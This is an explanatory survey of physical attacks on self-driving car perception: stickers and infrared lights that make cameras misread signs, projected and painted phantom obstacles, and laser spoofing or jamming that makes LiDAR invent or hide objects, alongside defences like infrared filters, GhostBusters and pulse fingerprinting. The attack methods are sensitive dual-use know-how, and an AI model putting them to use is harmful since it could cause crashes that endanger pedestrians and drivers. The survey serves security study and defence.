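McAfee's tape belongs to neither group, because it changed one speed limit into another. If a car with memory keeps its first reading of such a sign, the reading from farthest away determines which speed limit it displays. If later readings replace earlier ones, the nearest reading determines the display, and a driver approaching an altered stop sign might see the right and wrong signs in turn. Wang and colleagues left this question for later work.

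### Light that only the camera sees

An attacker who uses light instead of stickers or tape can switch it off, leaving nothing on the sign to find. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see but which may show up in the picture as red, purple or magenta. Some carmakers leave out the filter that would block it because infrared improves the camera's images at night.

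In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a spinning display of infrared lights in front of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. They filmed the signs from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres with a camera without an infrared filter, and ran the video through 12 vision models. With the lights off, the models read the signs correctly in nearly all cases. With the lights on, ResNet-50, one of the two models they studied most closely, misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. The other, ConvNeXt small, misread it in as few as 41% of frames at 5 metres, but in at least 77% at 10 metres or more.

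Other models did better at close range. YOLO11, a widely used detector, failed to recognise the stop sign in every frame at 15 and 20 metres but in none at 5 metres. Faster R-CNN, an older and slower detector, failed in only one of its eight tests, at 20 metres. When Kühr and colleagues moved the display to a less effective part of the sign, it had almost no effect within 10 metres on the two models they tried.

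A correct reading of a stop sign at 5 metres may come too late. A car at 25 mph needs about 21 metres to stop gently, assuming it slows by 3 metres per second squared, and about 9 metres in an emergency stop, assuming 7. Even a car that remembers signs would pass this stop sign before it could stop. Reading a speed limit sign late does little harm, because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards.

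Kühr and colleagues also drove towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park at no more than 10 km/h. Over five drives, seven models misread between 23% and 98% of the frames. No model misread every frame in any drive, so a car might still have stored the right limit from its first correct reading, but it might also have stored a wrong one.

The attack works only at dusk, at night and in dim places such as car parks, because the display can't spin fast enough for the short exposures that cameras use in bright daylight. Kühr and colleagues did not test it on a commercial car. When they used the same type of sensor with an infrared filter, the display disappeared from the picture, and two models that had misread every frame read every frame correctly. Adding a filter to cars already on the road would be difficult and could make their cameras less useful in the dark.

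They also wrote software that looks for the unnatural colours infrared light leaves in an image. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal pictures and caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the set-up. Its settings depend on the sensor, so each type of camera would need its own version.

The year before, a German team had demonstrated another infrared attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), projecting a pattern onto signs with equipment that cost less than $50. Earlier infrared attacks could make a model misread a sign, but the attacker could not choose what it read instead. This attack gave them that choice, which matters because a stop sign misread as a speed limit is more dangerous than one misread as a yield sign. They report success rates of up to 100% in various lighting conditions,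 and in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

"Up to 100%" is the best case and gives little indication of a typical one. Zimmer and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could submit images to the car's sign-reading model and see its confidence score for each answer, perhaps through a debugging connection. Few people outside a car company have that access. The researchers' method for detecting the attack had an F1 score of up to 99%, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi.

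The number of cars vulnerable to either infrared attack depends on how many have cameras without infrared filters. Zimmer and colleagues write that modern cars often lack the filter, citing the Tesla Model 3, but this is a general description of the market rather than a count.

### Patches designed on several models

An attacker who can't inspect a car's model may have more success designing a patch against several open models at once, because a pattern that fools them all is more likely to fool a closed model too. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed patches against two detectors together and adjusted the weight given to each as the design progressed.

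They then tested the patches on a third detector, SSD, using a large collection of everyday photographs. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it places and labels them. SSD scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch, 37.5 with the best earlier attack in the comparison, and 32.1 with the new patch. The new method is therefore a modest improvement on the earlier attack, and the detector still recognised many of the objects.

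Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as high but give only example pictures, not figures. The patches cover people, vehicles and other objects as well as signs, and none of the tests used a car. A lower average score on separate photographs also doesn't show that a patch would hide a sign for a car's whole approach, which would be necessary if the car keeps a record of signs it has already detected. An infrared filter wouldn't stop a printed patch, so developers need other defences, which a later section covers.

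### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

Wang and colleagues recorded what each car displayed, not how it drove. Many cars with driver assistance show the sign on the dashboard and let the driver decide what to do. If an attack hides a stop sign from one of these cars, the driver loses a reminder but can still see the sign through the windscreen. The risk is greater when the car uses signs to set its own speed, as McAfee's Tesla did, or when the driver has stopped paying attention.

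None of these tests used a robotaxi. If stickers hide a permanent sign from a robotaxi's cameras, the car still has the sign in its stored map. Wang and colleagues tested cars with signs on a car park roof, where no map would show them, so their results apply to the cameras alone. The same stickers would probably have less effect on a street that a robotaxi company has mapped.

Zimmer and colleagues note that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and in construction zones. They also expect that a car would probably brake if it read a 20 km/h sign where its map showed 80. They did not test this, but it seems a reasonable guess about a cautious planner. If they are right, a false sign could slow or stop a robotaxi even when the map contradicts it.

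A robotaxi can't protect itself from altered signs by always trusting its map, because road crews use temporary signs to override permanent ones, and ignoring a temporary sign would be as risky as ignoring suspicious cones. A later section covers a further problem, signs with written commands aimed at cars whose models can read text.

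## Can a picture, a projection or a dummy pass for a real obstacle?

Most of the altered signs relied on patterns that researchers had optimised against a model, but a realistic picture needs no such pattern. A detector is trained on photographs, which are flat, so a good picture of a pedestrian on a wall or a screen matches its training data. A car may then brake for a person who isn't there. A picture of an open road can also cause a car not to brake for the wall it covers.

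### How a camera judges distance

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. A 1.8-metre-tall person 30 metres away and a 60-centimetre picture of that person 10 metres away take up the same part of the image. Software has to use other cues to tell them apart. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) lists the cues people use, including linear perspective, shading, relative size and occlusion, where a nearer object hides part of a farther one. Models that estimate depth from a single image learn to rely on similar cues, and a painter can put all of them on a flat surface.

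For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues collected almost 3,000 scenes of illusions such as wall paintings, printed pictures and videos replayed on screens. The pictures and videos easily fooled models that estimate depth from one image. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) reports that flat patterns imitating holes in walls and floors also fool such models.

The surroundings of a painted illusion can help a depth model identify it as flat. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) gathered 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that appear three-dimensional. In one driving scene, a leading depth model correctly measured the road as flat when given the whole picture. When they cropped the picture to the painted area, the model's output showed obstacles rising from the road. All six models they tested made this kind of error. The same could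 happen in a car if a lorry hid most of the scene around a painting.

A second view from a different position helps a great deal. If two cameras sit a distance B apart and have focal length f, measured in pixels, a point at distance Z shifts between their images by

d = f × B ÷ Z

With a focal length (f) of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart (B), a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images, and a point 100 metres away shifts by 3. Every part of a painted wall at 20 metres also shifts by 15 pixels, including a painted distant horizon, so the software can detect that the horizon is paint. Yao and colleagues found that transparent glass and mirrors are a weakness of this method.

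As a car moves, even a single camera gets a second view of the scene. At 40 mph, a picture on a wall 20 metres ahead appears to grow by about 10% in a tenth of a second, while a real object 100 metres ahead appears to grow by about 2%. A car with only cameras therefore has enough information to detect a painted wall, if its software uses it.

### Projected people and half-second signs

The best-known experiments with false objects are in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), which defines a "phantom" as an image without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. The researchers tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver but doesn't control the car.

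On a closed road, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla travelling on cruise control, and the car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. In another test, they used a television screen beside the car's path as a stand-in for a digital billboard and showed an advertisement that contained a stop sign for half a second. Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye unit gave false notifications in response to signs in an advertisement and signs from a projector.

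The team showed the parked Tesla a projected stop sign for different lengths of time to find the shortest display it would detect. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The project's web page says that a 125-millisecond sign stopped the Tesla, but this figure probably belongs to the Mobileye unit. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. A driver could miss a sign shown for either length of time.

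The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no solid object for them to detect where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for anything its camera identifies as a person, even if no other sensor confirms it.

They also argue that an attacker could work at a distance, by flying a projector on a drone or hacking a billboard, and would leave no evidence at the scene. Their Tesla tests used neither a drone nor a real billboard. In an earlier experiment, *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues did fly a projector on a drone, and the Mobileye accepted the projected sign as real. The claim about evidence is doubtful for a car that records video, because the recording would show the false sign.

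The researchers reported their findings to Tesla and Mobileye, and Tesla has since replaced both the computers and the software. Later work has done more to extend the idea than to retest the same cars. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes hiding a false sign in a printed advertisement, which would need no projector. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), researchers projected false lane lines onto a test track, and the driving model followed them, making the steering deviate sharply. This supports the claim that projections can fool driving models in general, but it's weak evidence about any commercial car.

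### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues also built GhostBusters, software that uses the camera alone to check whether a detected sign is real. Four small neural networks each examine one property:

- **Light:** a projected or displayed sign often gives off more light than a real one.
- **Context:** a real sign usually stands on a post at the roadside, not in the middle of the road or in the sky.
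- **Surface:** bricks or leaves may show through a projected sign.
- **Depth:** as the car moves, a real sign shifts against its background, but a projection moves together with the surface it is on.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. In tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same job caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors cut the share of phantoms that fooled them from about 90% on average to under 1%.

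These results cover signs, not projected pedestrians. The phantoms came from only nine surfaces, all filmed at night. The team also adjusted the threshold until the software rejected no real signs in the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new roads. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would dismiss a real one every eight or nine days.

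### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes YouTube videos, blocked a road with a polystyrene wall that had a picture of the road on it. *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025) reports that Rober accelerated a Tesla Model Y to 40 mph, engaged Autopilot and crashed through the wall in clear daylight. A Lexus prototype with LiDAR stopped, because LiDAR measures the distance to a surface whatever picture is on it.

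The video also included a child-sized mannequin. The Tesla stopped when the mannequin was standing in the road and when it moved out into the road, but did not detect it in simulated fog and rain. The Lexus detected it every time.

Tesla's supporters accused Rober of switching Autopilot off just before the crash. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* reports that he published raw footage and said Autopilot had disengaged by itself 17 frames before the impact, while his feet were off the pedals. Whether Rober or the car switched Autopilot off, the disengagement came too late to explain the crash. At common video frame rates, 17 frames last 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 mph travels 5 to 13 metres in that time. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 23 metres, so a car that had detected the wall would already have been braking hard.

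Critics had a better point about the choice of system. Rober's title was about fooling a self-driving car, but he tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software, which also required driver supervision at the time. Brad Templeton (2025) called the test wrong for this reason, and a reader of his blog objected that many older Teslas were still on the road. Templeton replied that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a scene and that Rober should have tested the current state of the art. Both are right, because the test is evidence about the cars people owned but not about the best that cameras could do.

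The comparison with the Lexus was also uneven. Luminar, a LiDAR maker, supplied the car, and Singh's *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video* describes its software only as "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". Software that brakes for every surface in its path would pass this test easily but might stop unbearably often in traffic. The video didn't measure how often the Lexus would stop for no reason.

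Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test within days, using FSD on a closed course. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, describes the results:

| Car | Tesla computer | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y | Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Did not detect the wall in several attempts; Paul braked each time |
| Cybertruck | Hardware 4 | FSD 13 | Displayed the wall early and stopped by itself in every run |

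According to Futurism, Paul said the Model Y began to register the wall only when the car was close enough to touch it. So the failure was not limited to Autopilot, and a newer Tesla could avoid it without LiDAR.

It isn't clear which change made the difference. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software. It is also taller, so its cameras may have viewed the picture from an angle at which the painted road no longer lined up with the real one. Running both software versions on the same car would separate some of these causes. The cars in both videos had drivers, unlike the Cybercab, which Tesla has since put into service.

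Rober's and Paul's filmed demonstrations can show that a failure is possible, but they give little idea of how often it would happen. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* raised the question of how to test these systems properly but had no answer. A good start would be to change one thing at a time, repeat each run, publish the car's logs, and include runs on an open road to count needless stops.

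### Mannequins, T-shirts and advertisements

A mannequin in the road is a real obstacle, and so is a cardboard cut-out, which is flat but still occupies space. A car that stops for either has behaved correctly. Developers use dummies in tests because it would be unsafe to have a child run in front of a car.

Filmed dummy tests can be contentious. In 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, released a video of a Tesla striking a child-sized mannequin. Tesla's lawyers demanded that the video be taken down, and O'Dowd refused. Fortune (2022) reports that he was accused of acting for rival carmakers. A sponsor's interest in a result is a good reason to want an independent group to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the result false.

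A dummy would probably be more effective as a decoy beside the road than in it, since Apollo could wait permanently at traffic lights for a pedestrian standing off the road. If the perception system classified a dummy there as a pedestrian, the planner should wait in the same way. Wan and colleagues did not test this with a dummy, and a robotaxi's software might eventually detect that the figure never moves.

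Robotaxis have stopped for a real-looking stop sign in the wrong place. In one video, Jason Carr stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Waymos came to a complete stop and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) dates the video to May 2024. CarExpert reports that he repeated the stunt from the footpath after some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian, not the sign.

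Hiding the shirt was a useful check because the cars moved off while Carr was still there. But he chose which encounters to show, and he may have changed his position or posture. According to Carscoops, he suggested to viewers that the cars had mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, the mistake is hard to prevent with a simple rule, because a car that ignored every sign worn or held by a person would fail to stop for real road workers and school crossing guards.

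Pictures of people on buses and billboards can cause trouble by accident. Nassi's team found that a standard detector labelled people in roadside advertisements as real pedestrians. In another story, a driverless car stopped for the actors on a bus advertisement for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the story to undated remarks by a speaker called McDermid in London. The article casts doubt on whether the car was a Waymo, since the film came out in 2015, before Waymo had that name. The story is plausible, but it is too poorly documented to count as a Waymo failure.

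### Pictures that work from one viewpoint

Anamorphic art looks distorted from most places but forms a realistic object from one viewpoint. Street artists use it to paint what look like holes and boxes on pavements. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, studied whether such a picture on a road could make an approaching car detect a vehicle that isn't there. Unlike a projection, paint also works in daylight.

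The researchers chose the shape of the picture using one open detector, then tried it on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the weather, the lighting and the car's speed, from 20 to 50 mph. Under the best conditions, the false vehicle appeared in every frame once the car was within 7 or 8 metres. Between 3 and 9 metres, the attack reached 71% of the highest possible score in sunshine, 63% at night and 56% in rain.

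RetinaNet, the detector that was worst at recognising real vehicles, was also the hardest to fool. The picture works by resembling a car, so a better detector may be more vulnerable to it, unless the software also checks whether the object is solid.

Shuvo and Hossain argue that the false vehicle appears too late for a safe manoeuvre and so forces the car to brake hard. The late appearance also limits the effect. A car travelling at 30 mph that starts braking 8 metres away, at 7 metres per second squared, is still doing about 18 mph when it reaches the picture. It then drives over the picture, and the false vehicle disappears. The main danger is to anyone following closely. The late appearance is a clue that the vehicle is false, since a real stationary car would normally have been visible from much farther back.

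In a separate simulation of vehicles that warn one another by radio, Shuvo and Hossain assumed that a deceived car would broadcast an emergency message and that others would brake and reroute. The resulting traffic raised the peak age of safety information from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles, and to 321 with 120. The whole study was done on computers, so it did not test the effects of worn asphalt, imperfect paint or a slightly different camera height.

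### Braking for nothing and failing to brake

Projected pedestrians and painted walls exploit opposite errors, and a simple rule against one can cause the other. Suppose a developer instructs the software to ignore anything flat. The car would no longer brake for a picture on the road surface, but it might also ignore an upright wall. What matters is where the surface is and whether the car would hit it:

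| What is there | What the camera image suggests | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A person projected onto the road | A person ahead | Drive on |
| A vehicle painted on the road | A vehicle ahead | Drive on |
| A wall with a road painted on it | A clear road | Stop |
| A bus with a person pictured on its side | A person near the lane | React only to the bus |
| A mannequin in the lane | A person ahead | Stop |

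Waiting for more evidence has a similar drawback. A rule that an object must remain visible for half a second before the car brakes would prevent braking for many split-second phantoms. But suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. If the car brakes at once at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 13 metres and misses the child. If it waits half a second, it travels nearly 7 metres at full speed before braking and hits the child at about 18 mph.

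The car could instead brake gently while it checks. If it decelerates at 3 metres per second squared during that half-second and then brakes fully, it hits the child at about 10 mph. If the child is a projection, the car has slowed only from 30 to 27 mph, which a driver behind can easily cope with. Gentle braking makes both errors less harmful, but in this example the car avoids the collision only if it brakes hard from the start.

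## Do laser sensors and sensor fusion prevent deception?

A painted wall doesn't fool a LiDAR, but researchers have made LiDARs detect objects that weren't there and miss real pedestrians. If a car also has cameras and radar, whether deceiving one sensor is enough to mislead the car depends on how its software handles conflicting sensor data.

### How a LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time t, the distance is

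d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement at many vertical and horizontal angles, and the results form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots.

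*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a basic LiDAR accepts any suitable light that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. When several returns arrive, it typically keeps the strongest. An attacker with a laser can therefore replace true measurements with false ones. Well-timed pulses create points at chosen distances, and enough of these points look like an object. A constant stream of pulses instead produces random distances, so the points on real objects disappear. An attacker can also build an object whose shape makes the learned model misinterpret points that the sensor measured correctly.

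### From false points to missing pedestrians

In 2015 Petit and colleagues relayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it from 1 metre away and produced false points. A relayed pulse can't arrive sooner than a direct echo from the relay, so the false object appeared farther away than the attacker's equipment and in the same direction. Shin and colleagues removed this restriction in 2017. Older LiDARs fire on a fixed schedule, so a device that has detected a few pulses can predict the later ones and send false echoes early, which places a point close to the car. Shin's team controlled about 10 false points from up to 5 metres away. They also blinded the sensor with a strong continuous beam, but this hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than 4 seconds.

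A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, so 10 false ones are far too few to imitate it. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced Shin's attack on the VLP-16, a widely used 16-beam LiDAR made by Velodyne, and then searched for arrangements of points that the learned detector in Baidu's Apollo would mistake for a nearby obstacle. About 60 points were enough. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* used up to 200, arranged like a vehicle that is far away or partly hidden. Detectors learn to accept such sparse points as a vehicle because real vehicles in those positions return few.

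*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that hides real objects from LiDAR. Driving software usually discards returns that seem to come from very close to the sensor. The attack sends strong false echoes that appear to come from this zone. The LiDAR records them in place of the true echoes, and the software then discards them. In outdoor tests with a VLP-16, the attack worked from up to 10 metres away and hid a pedestrian walking in front of a stationary car. On a car moving at 5 km/h, it had a 92.7% success rate at removing 90% of an obstacle's points. In a simulated attack on Apollo, the car hit a pedestrian at a crossing and a stopped vehicle, but the simulation assumed that the attack removed every point.

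The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes *PLA-LiDAR*, a 2023 study by Jin and colleagues in which laser pulses could make a lidar system either miss a real object or detect one that wasn't there.

### Random timing and fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two features that make these attacks harder, although manufacturers added them to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. The first, timing randomisation, varies the interval between pulses. If a pulse leaves 50 nanoseconds earlier or later than an attacker expects, the false point lands 7.5 metres from its intended place. Since the error differs from point to point, the points meant to form a fake car scatter. With the second, pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends a small pattern for each measurement, such as two pulses with a particular gap, and accepts only echoes with the same pattern.

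Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured the effect of these features using nine LiDAR models. With better equipment than earlier teams, they injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 from 10 metres away, enough to draw a complete car. But the VLP-16 was the only model on which they could draw a chosen shape. Most earlier work had used this one sensor, so it provides little evidence about newer ones.

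They then added the errors they had measured to recorded road scenes and ran five detectors on them. The detectors accepted a false vehicle in 80% to 100% of cases without timing randomisation, and in an average of 16% to 34% with it. Training data made a large difference. One design accepted the scattered vehicle 10% of the time when trained on Apollo's private data and 16% when trained on a public Waymo collection, but 100% when trained on another collection, nuScenes. The nuScenes version could detect a vehicle from as few as 10 points, which makes a false car easy to create but a real one hard to hide. It was generally easier to hide real vehicles from the detectors that best resisted false ones.

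For hiding objects, Sato and colleagues used a rapid stream of pulses that needs no knowledge of when the LiDAR fires, so timing randomisation gives less protection. In one outdoor test, Apollo's detector lost five real cars for more than 10 seconds. They also simulated the attack on the full Apollo 7.0 system, with a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The table gives the collisions in 10 runs, according to how far away the car was when the attack began:

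| LiDAR | Protection | 10 metres | 15 metres | 18 metres or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car braking hard from 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop, so it should already be braking when an attack begins at 10 metres. The XT32 never lost enough points to cause a collision. Some random pulses matched its fingerprint, but they affected only about 100 points, and most of the vehicle remained visible.

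Those 100 points matter much more when an attacker is trying to create a false object. Fingerprinting at this strength reduced the success of false vehicles by only 3% on average, because many detectors classify 100 points as a vehicle. A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false points through, but it needs more pulses for each measurement, and eye-safety limits cap the total power. Splitting that power among N pulses cuts the sensor's range roughly by a factor of √N. With four pulses, a LiDAR that could detect objects at 200 metres would reach only about 100. Randomising the timing doesn't reduce range in this way, so Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

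### Attacks at road speed

For several years, the best defence against these attacks was the car's movement. An attacker has to keep a narrow beam on a small sensor, and no team had managed it on a car going faster than 5 km/h. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that follows the sensor automatically. They used it on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h along a private road, starting from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane.

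The first sensor, a Livox Horizon, randomises its timing. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the laser caused the misses at those distances.

The results for a fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128, are harder to interpret. The team used a stronger version of the attack that relies on partial knowledge of the sensor's scan. Between 50 and 70 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian every time, and without it the detector never missed the pedestrian. Between 20 and 30 metres at 60 km/h, the reported success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack. Taken at face value, these figures mean the attack made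 no difference at the distance where braking matters most.

The stationary tests are stronger evidence against fingerprinting. In these tests, the new attack hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32 sensor with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The XT32 had prevented every simulated collision in the earlier study.

The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware and used an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. When attacked at speeds of up to 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The tests were closed-loop, but the speeds were low and the vehicle detected obstacles with LiDAR alone. Nobody has yet tested the attack on a self-driving vehicle at 60 km/h, the speed used in the first test.

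| Study | Greatest range | Fastest vehicle | Main effect | Whole driving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | 1 metre | Stationary | False points | No |
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | 5 metres | Stationary | About 10 false points; brief blinding | No |
| Cao and colleagues | 10 metres | 5 km/h | Pedestrian hidden | In simulation |
| Sato and colleagues, nine sensors | 10 metres | Stationary | Five cars hidden | In simulation, at 40 km/h |
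| Sato and colleagues, road tests | 110 metres | 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden | On a real vehicle, at 5 and 15 km/h |

Attackers can also deceive a laser sensor with electromagnetic interference, which requires less careful aiming than light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes using it to hide a chosen object from a VLP-16 lidar. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, but only from within 4 metres. In one scenario, the attacker had to drive close behind the target car.

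### Misplacing the car on its map

False LiDAR points can also disrupt the map matching that a robotaxi uses to locate itself. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) attacked this step in tests with real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three matching methods tested. This weakens one defence against altered signs, because a car that miscalculates its position also miscalculates where signs and lane edges should be.

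A successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), works in more kinds of surroundings, but it assumes that the attacker knows the LiDAR's scan pattern. It may be much less effective against sensors with randomised timing, a countermeasure the paper recommends.

### Better sensors and warning signs

Research on protecting the sensor itself is at an early stage. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that none of the features in current LiDARs is enough to keep a car from missing pedestrians. It proposes using a neural network to recover the true point cloud from the full light signal, which contains more information than the distances a LiDAR normally outputs. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip with a stronger fingerprint. Its designers assume that an attacker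 knows how the defence works but can't predict the random values used for each pulse. This assumption is sensible because the attack on the AT128 exploited what an outsider can learn about a sensor.

Software can also look for traces that an attack leaves in the point cloud. A real object blocks the laser and casts a "shadow" of missing points behind it. If points are missing with no object in front of them, an attack may have removed an object from the data. Cao and colleagues tested a check for such false shadows, which caught 91.2% of attacks but also flagged 17.5% of normal data. A second check, which examines the data by direction, caught every attack and flagged only 0.02% of normal data. If that rate applies to each scan, a car whose LiDAR makes 10 scans a second would still get a false alarm about every eight minutes, so the warning would need to appear in several scans before the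 software acted on it.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that jamming is easier to notice because it abruptly changes the density of points. Its effects also end when the interference stops. It is harder to decide how the car should respond. The road-test team suggests slowing down, as a human driver would in poor visibility.

### Shapes and mirrors

Someone who places a misleading object doesn't have to stay and aim a laser. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, lists specially shaped objects as one of three basic ways to deceive LiDAR. A designer changes the object's surface in a computer model until a detector's confidence falls below its threshold for reporting an obstacle. Randomised timing and fingerprinting can't help because the LiDAR still measures the surface correctly.

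In 2020 Tu and colleagues designed objects of this kind against LiDAR alone. A team led by Yulong Cao extended the idea to systems that combine camera and LiDAR data in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). One shape can affect both sensors because it determines the outline and shading in the camera's picture and the position of the LiDAR's points. Adding a second kind of sensor therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check on the first.

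The limits are mostly practical. According to Cao and colleagues in *You Can't See Me*, the objects must match their design very accurately. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* notes that they also depend on particular models and affect only a small area. A shape designed for an open detector may do nothing to a robotaxi's private one, just as most published sign patterns failed on production cars. But because the object is real, the car may hit it if it escapes detection, whereas a false object made with lasers can at worst cause a needless stop or swerve.

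Mirrors are a simpler source of shared error. Suppose a large mirror stands 10 metres ahead and reflects a car 15 metres from the glass. A LiDAR pulse travels 25 metres to that car and returns by the same path. The LiDAR calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the car 25 metres ahead, behind the mirror. The camera image shows the reflection in the same place, so the two sensors agree, but both are wrong about what is directly ahead. Polished metal can reflect radar too. Glass-fronted buildings can produce similar reflections by accident, so developers have reasons besides security to deal with the problem.

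### When the camera and LiDAR disagree

Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian in the lane and the LiDAR detects nothing there. The software could brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, or only if both do. For illustration, suppose each sensor misses 2% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent:

| Situation | Brake if either reports | Brake only if both report |
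|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle missed, no attack | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| False stop, no attack | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Real obstacle missed when an attack hides it from the LiDAR | 2% | 100% |
| False stop when an attack shows the LiDAR a false obstacle | 100% | 1% |

An attacker can exploit either rule for handling two sensors that disagree about an obstacle. If the car brakes whenever one sensor reports an obstacle, anyone who can fool a single sensor can stop it. This may be what happened when a Tesla with radar and ultrasonic sensors braked for a projected pedestrian. But if the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, anyone who can blind one of them can hide a real one.

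Autoware had a rule of the second kind. It confirmed an obstacle only if the camera's detection and the LiDAR's overlapped by at least half. Cao and colleagues tested it alongside two learned fusion models, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, on 200 pedestrians and vehicles from real recordings. They deleted the LiDAR points that their attack would remove and left the camera images alone. These are the shares each model detected before and after the deletion:

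| Fusion model | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% → 4% | 72% → 6% |
| AVOD | 80% → 3% | 82% → 8% |
| Autoware's overlap rule | 63% → 0% | 44% → 0% |

Autoware's rule missed more than half of the vehicles even without an attack. That fits the pattern in the illustration, although differences between the detectors may also explain it. The learned models had no explicit rule that both sensors must agree, but they behaved much as if they had one. Both models use LiDAR points to place an object in three dimensions, so a clear picture of a pedestrian was not enough for them to detect one.

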